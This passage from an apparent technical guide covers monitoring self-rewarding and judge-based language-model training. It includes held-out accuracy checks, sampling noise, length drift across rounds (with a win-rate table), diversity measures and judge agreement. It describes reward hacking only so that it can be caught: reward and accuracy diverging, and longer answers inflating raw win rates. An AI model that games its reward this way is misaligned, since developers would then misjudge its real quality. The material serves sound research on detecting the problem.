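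The Qwen Team also tried two other rewards. In one, the judge decided whether the policy's prediction or an earlier model's was closer to the real output. Training was slow, partly because the judge's choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge guessed whether a prediction came from a real environment, and training barely progressed because the judge rejected too many good predictions. Having the real output does not guarantee a useful reward if a judge still has to decide how close each response is to it.

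### What to monitor during a run

The most informative check is accuracy on questions with known answers that the model never trains on. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* shows that accuracy and reward can rise together for a long time before they diverge, so developers should plot both. The question set has to be large enough to show the change. If accuracy is about 80 percent, chance alone can produce a difference of about 8 points between two separate samples of 200 questions, and about 3.5 points with 1,000. Using the same questions every time reduces this noise. Developers who use the results to choose a checkpoint need another set for the final evaluation, because the first set has influenced their choice.

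Where there are no answer keys, response length can give an early warning. Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral 7B Instruct, with these results:

| Round | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 characters |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 characters |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 characters |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 characters |

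Someone who saw only the raw win rate would conclude that every round had helped. But longer answers aren't always a bad sign. With the weaker Mistral model, SCIR's answers also doubled in length, while the length-controlled win rate more than doubled. Very short answers can be a problem too. When Chen and colleagues doubled DICE's length penalty, Zephyr's average answer shrank from 2,109 to 876 characters and its length-controlled win rate fell from 18.9 to 14.4 percent.

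Diversity needs a separate measure, because a model can become repetitive without writing longer or shorter answers. For questions with short answers, a simple measure is the chance that two samples give the same answer. In the earlier example of majority voting, this chance rises from 35 percent to about 87 percent after three updates. It doesn't show whether the model is settling on the right answer, so it is most useful alongside accuracy. Diversity in the training examples also matters. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training collapsed quickly when many examples came from the same interaction and shared a long opening. Using only one example from each interaction solved the problem.

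The distribution of preference strengths can show changes that don't appear in the average. A cluster near 0.5 may mean that the winning and losing responses have become too similar for the model to learn much from them. A cluster near 1 may mean that the better response is easier to identify, or that the judge has become overconfident. For methods like PSO that rescale the strengths, this check should use the judge's original values.

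High agreement between rounds is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that the judge has become more reliable or that it now repeats the same mistakes. In CREAM, the share of prompts with an agreement rate above 0.8 was 5 percent in the first reported comparison, 95 percent in the next and 71 percent in the last. Developers can check whether the judge has improved by having each round's judge assess the same set of labelled pairs, because any change in accuracy or confidence must then come from the judge and not from the responses.
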